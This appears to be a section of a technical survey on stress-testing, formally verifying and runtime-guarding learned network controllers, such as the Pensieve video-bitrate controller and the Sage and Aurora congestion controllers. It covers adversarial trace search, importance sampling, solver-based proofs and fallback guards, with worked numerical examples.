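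The planner used as Pensieve's reference also has an unfair advantage because it is given the future bandwidth. An adversary can learn to cut the link when Pensieve is likely to request a large chunk, and the planner will already have allowed for the cut. No real controller could always match that, so some regret may be unavoidable, as it would be for the two satellite viewers with identical inputs. BBR and Least Completion Time, the references for Sage and Park, were not given future conditions, so the gaps measured against them are better evidence of avoidable failure.

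### Earlier searches and the choice of reference

Searching for failures that a controller could have avoided predates ReGuard. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) trained an adversary to find conditions in which a protocol performs badly although good performance is possible. They applied it to video streaming and congestion control. Hè and colleagues describe this method and AdvNet as searches for the lowest raw reward, but other accounts contradict this. According to Xia and colleagues, the 2019 method maximises the gap between the protocol's performance and the best possible result, and penalises traces that are not smooth. AdvNet maximises the gap between the protocol's performance and that of a reference the user chooses.

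Genet, the training method of Xia and colleagues, searches for conditions in which a learned controller does worse than one hand-written rule, then adds them to its training. Indago, which Biagiola and Tonella introduced in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), trains a model on the controller's training logs to predict which conditions will make the controller fail. The search tries out conditions on this model, which takes less computation than the simulator, and simulates only those predicted to be most likely to cause a failure.

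| Method | What the search maximises | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Gilad et al. | Gap to the best possible result | Reinforcement learning |
| Genet | Average gap to one hand-written rule | Bayesian optimisation |
| Indago | Predicted chance of failure | Hill climbing or a genetic algorithm |
| AdvNet | Gap to a chosen reference | Genetic algorithm |
| ReGuard | Gap to the best of several references | Reinforcement learning |

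The reference partly determines which failures a search can find. When Xia and colleagues used Cubic as the reference rule for training a congestion controller, random packet loss rarely appeared as a weakness, because Cubic also copes badly with loss. A search that compared Sage only with Cubic might have missed the lossy link on which BBR did so well. In AdvNet, with throughput and delay weighted equally, only 6 of 16 references exposed a large weakness in BBR. These results are a good argument for using a portfolio of references.

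Searching for conditions where a controller falls furthest short of the best possible result can turn up cases where no controller could do much better. Xia and colleagues compared two sets of traces and found that the controller was further from the optimum on the one with frequent small fluctuations. Training on that set barely helped, while training on the other improved results on both. The larger gap seems to have come mostly from fluctuations that no controller could predict.

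ReGuard's lead over these methods is hard to interpret. Genet is designed to choose useful training conditions, so it averages the gap over ten random environments with the same settings and can easily miss a single disastrous trace. For Pensieve and Sage, the next-best method was random generation. On Pensieve, the random scenarios had gaps of about 10,000 points, compared with only 15 to 20 for those from Indago, Genet and Gilad et al. The random generator drew from the full range of conditions, so this ranking may mostly reflect how slow a link each method allowed.

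### Noise, and failures in hand-written controllers

AdvNet tests the real congestion-control code in Linux on an emulated link. Each scenario has a fixed queue size and a list of time intervals, each with its own bandwidth and delay. In most experiments, bandwidth ranged from 1 to 100 Mbps, so the search couldn't succeed by cutting off the link.

When a search runs real code, small differences in timing change the result from one run to the next. If it tries hundreds of traces and returns the one with the largest gap, it will tend to pick one that had an unlucky run. Ahmed and colleagues found that such traces looked much less damaging when tested again. They now spend the last tenth of the search time retesting the top 25, dropping the weaker half after each round until no more than five remain. ReGuard's emulation of Sage is open to the same error, because ReGuard's theorem concerns expected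 rewards and a single run can overstate the expected gap.

The hand-written controllers had serious failures too. Ahmed and colleagues compared all 17 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, and each did substantially worse than at least one other under conditions that AdvNet found. When the score counted only throughput, BBR fell more than 80% behind every other controller. AdvNet had kept the link's delay high for about a second and then cut it, so later packets overtook earlier ones. This triggered a kernel bug that left BBR waiting for a timeout.

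AdvNet did not find that bug in a newer kernel, but it still found conditions in which BBR did much worse than Cubic. Sage's 94% loss to BBR is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that BBR is safer overall. An operator choosing between Sage and BBR should search for failures in both, with the same limits and effort.

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to vary the bandwidth against each of six congestion controllers. The two controllers that use learning, Orca and Canopy, lost 12% and 7% of their bandwidth utilisation, while the four hand-written ones lost between 17% and 30%. Chen and colleagues think the learned controllers did better because they adjusted more precisely to changes in bandwidth. They didn't report results for Sage in this comparison, and two learned controllers are too few to support a general rule. Still, the result is evidence against assuming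 that a hand-written controller will be more robust.

### Inputs that no network could produce

An engineer could change the controller's inputs directly. Researchers often test image classifiers this way, making small changes to the pixels until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The method is fast because they can calculate from the neural network which changes will affect the output most.

A controller's inputs depend on one another. Suppose Pensieve's last chunk had a bitrate of 1,850 kbps and lasted 4 seconds, so it contained 7.4 megabits. If it arrived in 3.7 seconds, the measured throughput must be 2 Mbps. A test that raises the throughput to 4 Mbps without changing the bitrate or download time implies that 14.8 megabits arrived, which is twice the chunk's size. Pensieve might respond badly to this input, but a working system would never produce it.

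Sage has 69 inputs, many of them averages over overlapping periods, so contradictions are even easier to create. For example, Hè and colleagues note that the link's queue couldn't produce a high delivery rate together with severe, persistent loss. The inputs must also be consistent over time, because each one partly reflects the controller's earlier actions. Checking this consistency would require a model of the whole system. ReGuard changes only the network, so every input follows from something that happened in the simulator or emulator.

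Directly changing a controller's inputs is still useful for testing how it handles faulty measurements. Chen and colleagues distorted the minimum round-trip time reported to four controllers by up to 50% in either direction. Canopy lost 3% of its bandwidth utilisation, Orca 8%, Vegas 10% and BBR 15%. The researchers present this as a test of how strongly each controller depends on one measurement, and use changes in bandwidth as the more realistic test.

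### From one failure to a failure rate

A search shows that a failure is possible, but is little help in estimating how often it will happen. ReGuard searches for scenarios where the controller does badly, so even if it returns 100 scenarios and the controller fails in all of them, the failure rate in service could still be one in ten or one in a billion.

Importance sampling can turn deliberately difficult tests into an estimate of the real rate. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in service, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. If $p(e)$ is the probability of scenario $e$ in service and $q(e)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from $n$ runs is

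$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{p(e_i)}{q(e_i)}$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one session in 1,000 has a sudden, lasting drop in network speed. The controller freezes badly in 20% of these sessions and never in the others, so its overall failure rate is one in 5,000 sessions. An ordinary test of 1,000 sessions has an 82% chance of containing no failures.

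The tester instead puts a drop in half of the 1,000 sessions. About 100 of those 500 sessions freeze. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, because drops are 500 times as common in the test as in service. The estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0002,$$

which is the correct rate of 0.02%. Its 95% interval is about ±19%. An ordinary test would need roughly 555,000 sessions for the same precision.

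The method depends on knowing how common the dangerous condition is. If drops really occur in one session in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. Operators can count drops in their service logs, but logs contain the least data on rare conditions.

Oversampling some conditions can also make the tester miss failures in others. Suppose the controller also freezes in one ordinary session in 5,000, for an unrelated reason. The true rate is now about 0.04%. But the test contains only 500 ordinary sessions, so there is a 90% chance that none of them freezes and the tester reports half the true rate. If one does freeze, its weight of about 2 adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, making it several times too high. Including enough ordinary sessions in the test limits this risk.

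Long scenarios are even harder because the weight is a product over all the steps. If an adversary doubles the probability of what happens at each of 48 chunks, the weight of the whole trace is $1/2^{48}$, or about one in 280 trillion. A few traces with unusually large weights can then determine the entire estimate. The method works better when the adversary follows the normal conditions most of the time and changes the probabilities only at the few moments that matter.

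### Rare-event testing in driving and robotics

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) combined a search for failures with importance sampling to test controllers for a racing car and a humanoid robot, both simulated. A well-trained controller fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained a model to predict failures using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same controller. They used these predictions to choose which starting conditions to test, then weighted the results to estimate the failure rate. They reported finding failures and estimating their rates orders of magnitude faster than with random testing. The method relies on the finished controller failing under roughly the same conditions as its weaker versions, so it could miss a weakness that appears late in training.

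Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the cars around a self-driving vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. The training used only safety-critical moments and left out uneventful driving. Because they knew how likely each manoeuvre was in a model of normal traffic, they could weight the results to estimate a crash rate. They reported speeding up the evaluation by 1,000 to 100,000 times. The accuracy of the crash rate depends on the traffic model, and the estimate would not account for a hazard missing from that model, such as a flooded road.

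Later work has developed the search more than the estimate. *DreamTest* (2026) traces Indago's failure predictor back to Uesato and colleagues. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago to also reward scenarios that differ from one another, because a search can otherwise return many versions of the same failure. A later comparison of five kinds of predictor found that the best one depended on the task. *DreamTest* replaces the predictor with a learned model of how the environment responds, so the search can try a scenario in the model before running it in the simulator.

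For network controllers, a description of a failure may be more useful than a formal estimate of its probability. Nobody knows how likely the exact job sequences that ReGuard generated for Park are. But an operator can count in the service logs how many small jobs went to a slow server while a fast one was idle.

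## Proving properties of a controller

A search for failures can miss one, but a proof can rule them out because it covers every input in a stated range. Testing every input is impractical for a controller like Pensieve, where trying just ten values for each of the 25 inputs would take $10^{25}$ tests. But a proof covers only the property that engineers write down, so they have to state exactly what the controller should never do.

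### Turning a network into constraints

Most of the networks in this section consist of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. An invented example has one input $x$, the recent throughput in Mbps, and two units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x - 5).$$

The output is $y = 2h_1 - h_2$. The controller picks the lowest bitrate if $y$ is zero or negative, and a higher one otherwise. An engineer wants to prove that it never picks the lowest bitrate when throughput is between 2 and 4 Mbps.

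Interval bound propagation is a quick method that carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. Over this range, $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 3, so $y$ lies between $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$ and $2 \times 3 - 0 = 6$. Because the lower limit is negative, the method fails to prove the property. This limit is too low, since $y$ could reach -1 only if $h_1$ were at its smallest while $h_2$ was at its largest, which cannot happen because both grow with $x$.

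Splitting the range at 3 Mbps gives tighter bounds. From 2 to 3 Mbps, $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at least 1. From 3 to 4 Mbps, $h_1$ is at least 2 and $h_2$ is at most 3, so $y$ is again at least 1. The property therefore holds over the whole range.

An exact method describes each unit to a solver as two cases. For $h_2$, either $2x \le 5$ and $h_2 = 0$, or $2x \ge 5$ and $h_2 = 2x - 5$. (The unit $h_1$ is always positive here.) The solver then searches for a violation, which is an $x$ between 2 and 4 with $y \le 0$. In the first case $y = 2x - 2$, which is positive throughout the range, and in the second case $y = 3$, so there is no violation and the property holds. If there were one, the solver would return the value of $x$ as a counterexample, which the engineer could feed to the controller.

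A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. The larger of the two Pensieve networks that Zangooei and colleagues analysed has 896 units, which allows more than $10^{269}$ combinations. Solvers can discard most of these in large groups, but they still run out of time on some questions.

### Properties of one decision

The simplest properties concern a single decision. For video, an engineer might require that the controller never picks 300 kbps when the buffer is full and the last eight throughput measurements were all above 5 Mbps.

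Eliyahu and colleagues introduced whiRL in 2021 to check properties of this kind. They applied it to Pensieve, to a learned congestion controller called Aurora and to DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs. One such property is that Pensieve should not pick 4,300 kbps when the buffer holds at most one chunk and recent throughput was very low. Zangooei and colleagues call these point properties, because the engineer has to choose particular conditions and a particular action. A proof for one extreme case doesn't cover the many ordinary inputs between the extremes.

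They instead compare two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. Let $\pi(x)$ be the bitrate that the controller picks for input $x$, and $s$ a small change in that input. The property is

$$f(\pi(x),\ \pi(x+s)) \le d \quad \text{for every allowed } x \text{ and } s,$$

where $f$ measures the change in the decision and $d$ is the largest change the engineer accepts. The engineer no longer has to know the right bitrate for any input, only how it should respond to a change. They tested Pensieve on three properties of this form.

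| Property | Change in the inputs | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity utilisation | Measured throughput rises | Bitrate falls by three levels or more |
| Rebuffering avoidance | Buffer level rises | Bitrate falls by three levels or more |
| Robustness | Inputs shift in either direction | Bitrate changes by three levels or more |

(The paper sets the tolerance at three levels, but its list of forbidden outcomes includes drops of exactly three.)

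The solver receives two copies of the network and a separate query for each forbidden pair of bitrates, such as 1,850 kbps before the change and 300 kbps after it. The first two properties have six forbidden pairs each, and robustness has 12. A property holds only if all its forbidden pairs are impossible.

These properties are much weaker than a rule that more throughput never lowers the bitrate. A controller that dropped from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps when throughput rose would pass, because that is a drop of only two levels. The inputs also change by at most 0.01 at a time, so a controller could drop further over several small rises without violating them.

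### What the analysis found in Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues analysed two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, at several points during training. They limited each query to 600 seconds, so a solver could spend up to an hour on the six queries for one version and up to two hours on the 12 robustness queries.

At the end of training, the larger network still violated the capacity utilisation property in a few cases, where it lowered the bitrate by at least three levels after a tiny rise in measured throughput. Some queries that the solvers had proved safe earlier in training became unsafe later, so an operator who retrains a controller has to repeat the proofs. For the other two properties, the solvers proved most queries safe when the inputs stayed within the middle 60% or 80% of their ranges.

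Many queries timed out over the full ranges, especially robustness queries. The smaller network had about 45% fewer undecided queries than the larger one, although the two earned nearly the same reward in training, so an operator who wants proofs could reasonably choose the smaller network. Using several solvers also helps. For the larger network, about 60% of the answered queries were answered by one of the two solvers but not the other.

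The 80% figure applies to each input separately. If the six inputs that describe the available versions stay fixed and the other 19 vary, the middle 80% of each range covers only $0.8^{19}$, or 1.4%, of the possible combinations. The middle 80% also excludes the lowest tenth of buffer levels, where a stall is most likely.

The same study's results for Aurora suggest that these omissions matter. The solvers proved all three of Aurora's properties over the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three.

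Some violations may be harmless, though, because the queries also cover contradictory inputs, like those that can result from changing a controller's inputs directly. Covering these inputs makes a proof stronger, but it also means that a counterexample may never occur in deployment. Zangooei and colleagues suggest adding constraints to exclude unrealistic cases. An engineer should at least check whether a counterexample could occur before retraining the controller to remove it.

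A controller can also pass all three tests and still perform badly. One that always requested the top bitrate would pass because its choice never changes, but Pensieve did nearly the same in the Starlink replays where it stalled badly.

### Properties over several steps

A stall often results from several decisions, each of which changes the inputs to the next. To prove anything about stalls, engineers need a model of what happens between decisions. For video, the buffer equations provide most of this model, but engineers also have to make assumptions about the network.

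Suppose each video chunk lasts 4 seconds and every download averages at least 1 Mbps. The engineer proves that whenever the buffer holds $b$ seconds of video, with $b \geq 4$, the controller's next request is for a chunk of at most $b$ megabits. That chunk arrives within $b$ seconds, so playback doesn't stall while it downloads. It then adds 4 seconds of video, which leaves at least 4 seconds in the buffer for the next decision. If playback starts with 4 seconds in the buffer, the same argument applies at every later step, so the session never stalls.

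The guarantee no longer holds if the assumption fails. With 5 seconds in the buffer, the controller may request a 1,200 kbps chunk, which is 4.8 megabits. At 0.5 Mbps the download takes 9.6 seconds, and the picture freezes for 4.6 seconds.

Most proofs require the solver to examine several decisions together, using one copy of the network for each decision and constraints that link each decision to the network's next inputs. In bounded model checking, the solver looks for a violation within $k$ steps of a starting state. This can find a fault but can't rule out one that takes more than $k$ steps to appear.

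*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) reports that the original whiRL tool found violations but could prove useful properties only under strong assumptions, such as that a run ends after very few steps. The paper's new version, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction. To prove that a controller eventually does something, the solver looks for $k$ consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which the controller fails to do it. If no such sequence exists, the controller cannot go $k$ steps without doing it, however long the run.

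Amir and colleagues used this to prove two properties of Aurora that whiRL had been unable to prove. The first is that when Aurora's measurements keep showing low delay and no packet loss, it raises its sending rate at least once in every two decisions ($k = 2$). The second is that when the measurements stay poor, it lowers its rate at least once in every five. The first proof took a few seconds on a desktop computer. The second took about 4.5 hours and linked five copies of the network, which have 240 hidden units in total, compared with 48 in a single copy.

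These proofs assume very little about the network, only that the measurements stay good or stay poor and carry over correctly from one decision to the next. They don't establish whether a real link would still look uncongested after Aurora raised its rate.

Amir and colleagues also trained several more versions of Aurora to about the same average reward, then examined when each one failed to slow down despite signs of heavy packet loss. The main sign was the ratio of Aurora's sending rate to the rate at which the data arrived. Some versions failed only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on how high the ratios were. Versions with similar average rewards could therefore behave quite differently on unfamiliar networks.

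### Repairing a car-following controller

When a proof fails, engineers still have to fix the controller. Blocking the last action before a crash may not help if a car is already too close to stop. Retraining can remove one fault and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to find an earlier action to change.

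In the main test, a simulated car approaches another moving at a constant speed. Every tenth of a second, the controller receives the distance and relative speed and sets the acceleration. Its inputs form a grid of roughly 6,700 cells, and it takes one fixed action in each, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate a neural network.

The verifier begins with boxes that contain all the starting states. It uses the equations of motion to compute new boxes that contain every state the car could reach by the next decision, and it also checks the moments in between. It repeats this until a step produces no states outside the boxes from the step before. If no box has touched the collision region by then, no run from those starting states can ever end in a collision.

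If a box touches that region, ReachECO tries other actions in the cell the car came from. If none leads to safety, it goes back another step and looks for an action that can be followed by safe ones. Different repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all. The verifier then checks the repaired controller.

Before repair, five trained versions of the controller collided in 12.2% to 33.4% of 1,000 runs. After repair, none collided, and the verifier certified all five for runs of unlimited length. Their mean reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Verification and repair took about 2 seconds when ReachECO used a formula for the states in which a crash was already unavoidable. It took about 19 seconds without the formula and with full braking as the only alternative action to try.

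Kresse and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network further, with a reward for keeping a safe distance. After 200,000 more steps, none of the five runs had produced a collision-free controller.

### What the certificate adds to clean runs

By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 0.3%, and only for starting states drawn the same way. The certificate rules out collisions from every starting state in the set, including those that a random test would almost never draw.

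In a second task, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 runs without a safety violation, but the verifier still found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The runs had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the original controller may have been safe there, because the boxes also contain states that the car can't reach. The repair was worthwhile if an operator needed the certificate, but it doesn't prove that the 1,000 runs had missed a real fault.

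The certificate is only as good as its assumptions. In the car-following test, the car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. When it closes on the other car at 30 m/s, it needs

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 100} = 4.5 \text{ metres}$$

to avoid a collision. At 8 m/s², which is closer to hard braking in an ordinary car, it would need 56 metres. The certificate also assumes that the car in front never brakes and that the measurements are exact. The starting states cover about 96% of those from which a car closing in from within 100 metres can still avoid a crash. Nobody could use this certificate to approve a real car, although the method could be run again with realistic brakes.

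Scaling to more inputs is a harder problem. The car-following controller has two inputs. On a simulated spacecraft-docking task with four inputs, the method took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller. Pensieve has 25 inputs, and a grid as fine as the one for the car-following controller would have about $10^{48}$ cells, so the method would need a much coarser grid or a simpler controller.

### Training towards a property

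Canopy uses a verifier during training so that the controller learns to satisfy a property as well as to earn reward. It builds on Orca, a learned congestion controller that can multiply or divide the congestion window chosen by the hand-written rule Cubic by up to four. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of Canopy under its original name.

Yang and colleagues found that Orca could get stuck. In one test on an emulated link with little delay, Cubic kept raising the window above 100 and Orca kept cutting it to below 50, which left much of the link unused. They therefore required that the window never shrink when recent queueing delays have all been low, and never grow when those delays have all been high. For a separate version of the controller, they required that an error of up to 5% in the inputs change the window by no more than 1%.

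A verifier that answered only yes or no would give training little to work with, because a controller that nearly satisfies the property would get the same answer as a hopeless one. Yang and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation to compute a range of possible changes to the window, and score the share of that range that the property allows. If the window must not grow and the range runs from -6 to +2, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Training then maximises

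$$(1-\lambda)R + \lambda V$$

where $R$ is Orca's usual reward, $V$ is the verifier's score and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The usual reward is still necessary, because a controller that never changed the window would satisfy both delay rules perfectly.

| Property | Decisions fully certified, early Canopy | Compared with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window never grows at high delay | 50% to 66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
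| Window never shrinks at low delay | 62% to 71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Small errors barely change the window | 44% to 70% | Orca: under 5% |

The ranges cover different kinds of link. For each decision, the verifier varied the delay measurements and kept the other measurements at their observed values, so a certified decision isn't proven safe for every possible input. An uncertified decision may be a real violation, or the computed range may be too wide, as in the two-unit example.

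The measured delays suggest that training on the verifier's score improved the controller's behaviour and didn't just make the network easier to bound. The controller trained on the delay rules had a 95th-percentile delay 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers, and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones, while using a similar share of the bandwidth. This is useful evidence about bad outcomes, though it comes from 22 emulated traces.

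### Can a model of the network be good enough?

An engineer who runs a real network could object that these proofs are about models. Capacity depends on other people's traffic, radio conditions and unobserved queues. Even a replay of a real recording can give the wrong download time for a chunk other than the one recorded. A proof that assumes at least 1 Mbps doesn't cover a viewer whose link falls to 0.5 Mbps. Weakening the assumption doesn't solve the problem, because if the model allows the link to fail completely at any moment, no controller can guarantee playback without stalls.

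The objection applies strongly to claims that a controller will never stall or crash, but much less to properties of a single decision, which describe only how the controller responds to its inputs. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a proof of such a property covers every hidden state of the network that could produce those inputs.

Violations of these properties can also be obvious faults. Zangooei and colleagues analysed CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In one lightly loaded state, it allocated 3 units to a group, but changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raised the allocation to 29, nearly all the capacity available. An engineer can recognise this as a fault without modelling the radio network.

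A proof that depends on an assumption can also help an operator estimate risk. If playback can't stall while every download averages at least 1 Mbps, only sessions with a slower download can stall. If 0.5% of sessions in the service logs have one, the stall rate is at most about 0.5%. The operator would have to allow for the effect of chunk size on measured speed, but the share of sessions with a slow download is still easier to estimate than how a neural network will behave under every network condition.

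Proofs are less useful when the controller lacks information. The controller receives identical inputs for the two satellite viewers, so no property of those inputs and the chosen bitrate can distinguish the good decision from the bad one.

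## Monitoring and correcting the controller in service

Proofs depend on assumptions and searches can miss failures, so engineers often deploy a learned controller together with a runtime guard. The guard is a separate check that can change or replace the controller's action while the system runs. Because the system's behavior then depends on both, engineers have to test them together.

Testing the controller and the guard separately is not enough, because the guard changes the controller's later inputs. For example, Pensieve relies heavily on the bitrate of the last chunk. If a guard lowers that bitrate, Pensieve's next request may change.

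### One guarded decision

The guard in SafeSABR checks each request against a deliberately cautious forecast of network capacity. Let $\hat{c}$ be the forecast, $b$ the seconds of video in the buffer and $g$ a safety margin in seconds. A chunk of size $S$ passes if

$$S / \hat{c} \le b - g.$$

If the requested chunk passes, the guard does not change the request. Otherwise, it picks the highest passing bitrate below the one requested, or the lowest bitrate if none passes.

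In an invented example with the Starlink bitrates, the buffer holds 12 seconds, the margin is 2 seconds and the last chunk was at 120 Mbps. The controller requests another 4-second chunk at 120 Mbps, which is 480 megabits. At the forecast throughput of 40 Mbps, that download would take 12 seconds, more than the 10 seconds allowed. A chunk at 60 Mbps would take 6 seconds, so the guard fetches that one instead.

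If the real speed turns out to be 30 Mbps, the 60 Mbps chunk takes 8 seconds to download. Playback continues, and the next buffer level is 12 - 8 + 4 = 8 seconds. The original request would have taken 16 seconds and frozen the picture for 4 seconds. The table adds two worse cases.

| Forecast | Real speed | Bitrate fetched | Stall with guard | Stall without guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
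| 40 Mbps | 30 Mbps | 60 Mbps | 0 s | 4 s | Failure prevented |
| 40 Mbps | 150 Mbps | 60 Mbps | 0 s | 0 s | Needless intervention |
| 130 Mbps | 20 Mbps | 120 Mbps | 12 s | 12 s | Failure missed |

The needless intervention lowers the Starlink score by 180 points, as much as 4.5 seconds of stall would. Of those points, 60 are for the lower picture quality, 60 for the drop in quality and 60 for the return to higher quality.

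### What to measure

An evaluation of a guard needs at least four numbers: how many failures it prevents, how many it causes, how many times it intervenes needlessly, and how much it lowers the average score.

In the buffer equations, lowering a bitrate makes the current download finish sooner. The controller's next large request then starts at a different time, which may be just before a drop in speed.

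Suppose engineers replay 1,000 traces with and without a guard, and the number of sessions that stall badly is 40 without it and 15 with it. The guard may have prevented 25 bad stalls and caused none, or prevented 30 and caused 5. Engineers can tell which by comparing the two runs of each trace. A live trial that randomly switches the guard on for half the viewers would show only the net change, because each session runs either with the guard or without it.

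Needless interventions are also hard to count in service. After each intervention, an operator can use the measured speed to estimate whether the original request would have stalled. But the guard fetched a smaller chunk, and small chunks often download at lower speeds. The estimate therefore overstates the risk of a stall, and the operator counts too few needless interventions.

### Switching to a fallback controller

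An early design replaces the learned controller altogether when conditions look unfamiliar. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) combined Pensieve with buffer-based control and tested three signals for deciding when to switch from the first to the second.

The first signal is unusual input. At each step, the system calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last 10 throughput measurements. A statistical model of the training data then classifies the recent sequence of these pairs as familiar or unfamiliar. Three unfamiliar results in a row trigger the switch.

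For the second signal, Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve from different random starting weights and measured how much their bitrate probabilities disagreed. The third signal is the disagreement among five networks that estimate future reward, also trained from different starting weights. For both signals, the system discards the two outputs furthest from the average and switches if the disagreement among the remaining three fluctuates too much for several steps.

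The tests used two sets of real mobile traces, from Norway and Belgium, and four synthetic sets. When training and test traces came from the same set, Pensieve beat buffer-based control on all six sets. The guarded versions scored between the two, so adding the guard reduced Pensieve's advantage in familiar conditions.

In the other 30 combinations, the training and test traces came from different sets. Pensieve usually did worse in these than buffer-based control, and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three guards improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst results across the 30 combinations.

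Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three guards scored the same in familiar conditions, which makes the comparison fair. Disagreement between copies of Pensieve was the weakest signal, and its mean result was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the copies had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions and the threshold had to be high. The unusual-input signal had the best mean result and the best worst-case result. It also took by far the least time to train, under 8 seconds, compared with about 8 hours for each copy of Pensieve.

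Each score covers a whole dataset, so the "worst result" is for the worst pair of datasets and doesn't describe the worst sessions. The unusual-input signal also seems poorly suited to sudden drops. One slow download changes a mean of 10 measurements only a little, and the system waits for three warnings before it switches, by which time the video may already have frozen.

A guard that hands control to a fallback also needs a rule for handing it back. In the simulated web service of Hamadanian and colleagues, the fallback took over and stopped sending duplicate requests when any server's queue passed 50 jobs. It returned control only when every queue was below 3 jobs. With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth whenever a queue stayed near it.

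### SafeSABR's ablation

SafeSABR's guard intervenes in individual decisions and leaves the rest to the learned controller. Xie and colleagues started with a controller trained only by imitation, then tested the guard and risk-aware training (reinforcement learning with a penalty for long stalls) separately and together.

| Training | Guard | Average score | Mean stall in the worst 5% | Severe-stall rate |
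|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No | 4,738 | 49.3 s | 28.7% |
| Imitation, then risk-aware training | No | 4,684 | 30.1 s | 17.3% |
| Imitation only | Yes | 4,658 | 29.7 s | 9.7% |
| Imitation, then risk-aware training | Yes | 4,631 | 22.7 s | 7.2% |

The guard alone reduced severe stalls more than risk-aware training alone did. Reinforcement learning without the penalty for long stalls lowered the severe-stall rate to 22.8%, accounting for about half of the total reduction. But it raised the average stall in the worst 5% of sessions to 54.3 seconds, so the penalty mattered most for the worst sessions.

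In the full system, the guard changed 4.3% of requests, or about two per 48-chunk session. The average score was 2.3% lower than with imitation alone. This understates the loss of picture quality, because shorter stalls offset much of the drop in score. The score for quality and smoothness, which excludes the stall penalty, fell from about 5,094 to 4,731, or 7%.

In a difficult session that Xie and colleagues chose as an illustration, the guard cut total stall time from 31.4 to 2.9 seconds and raised the score from 1,389 to 2,567. A guard can therefore raise the score of a bad session while lowering the average score.

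### Fixed and adaptive guards

SafeLink-Agent attaches guards to existing controllers and adjusts them as new network conditions appear. Xie and colleagues compared a fixed guard, which applies one rule to all traces, with an adaptive guard that changes its rule when, for example, the buffer is low or the link looks risky.

| Controller | Guard | Average score | Severe-stall rate | Requests changed |
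|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | None | 4,373 | 38.5% | 0% |
| | Fixed | 4,311 | 12.3% | 11.3% |
| | Adaptive | 4,271 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Pensieve | None | 4,130 | 44.5% | 0% |
| | Fixed | 4,290 | 12.3% | 21.4% |
| | Adaptive | 4,234 | 10.1% | 21.9% |
| Comyco | None | 4,427 | 34.1% | 0% |
| | Fixed | 4,339 | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| | Adaptive | 4,291 | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The fixed guard removed at least about two thirds of the severe stalls for every controller. It lowered the average score by 1.4% for SABR and 2.0% for Comyco. Pensieve's average score rose by 3.9% because it had been losing so many points to stalls, but its score for picture quality and smoothness alone fell by about 17%.

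Switching to the adaptive guard lowered the score by roughly another 1% and reduced severe stalls by a modest 1 to 3 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a total of 681 sessions, which would mean that SABR had only nine fewer sessions with severe stalls under the adaptive guard.

The three controllers also performed much more alike with the fixed guard. Their scores for quality and smoothness had ranged from about 4,830 to 5,350, but afterwards all were between 4,420 and 4,450, with nearly equal severe-stall rates. The guard seems to have determined much of the result, so the remaining failures may reflect its forecasts more than the controllers.

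In one hard session, playback froze for a total of 44.9 seconds without a guard. The fixed guard changed 14 of the 48 requests and reduced the total to 13.3 seconds, still a severe stall. The adaptive guard changed 16 requests and reduced it to 4.2 seconds.

In SafeLink-Agent, a language model proposes changes to the controller as a structured patch with limited settings, but it can't apply them. The system replays the patched controller on traces where the old one failed, then on traces where the old one did well to check for new harm. For learned controllers, the number of severe sessions a patch prevents must also exceed the number it introduces, so the rule takes into account failures that the guard causes.

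Xie and colleagues tested whether a quick check on a few traces could replace the full replay. One patch for robust MPC passed the quick check under all four kinds of network condition but failed the full replay under two of them, because 2.6% of sessions still had severe stalls, above the 1% limit. This is expected, since at a true rate of 2.6%, a check on 20 traces has a 59% chance of finding no severe stall.

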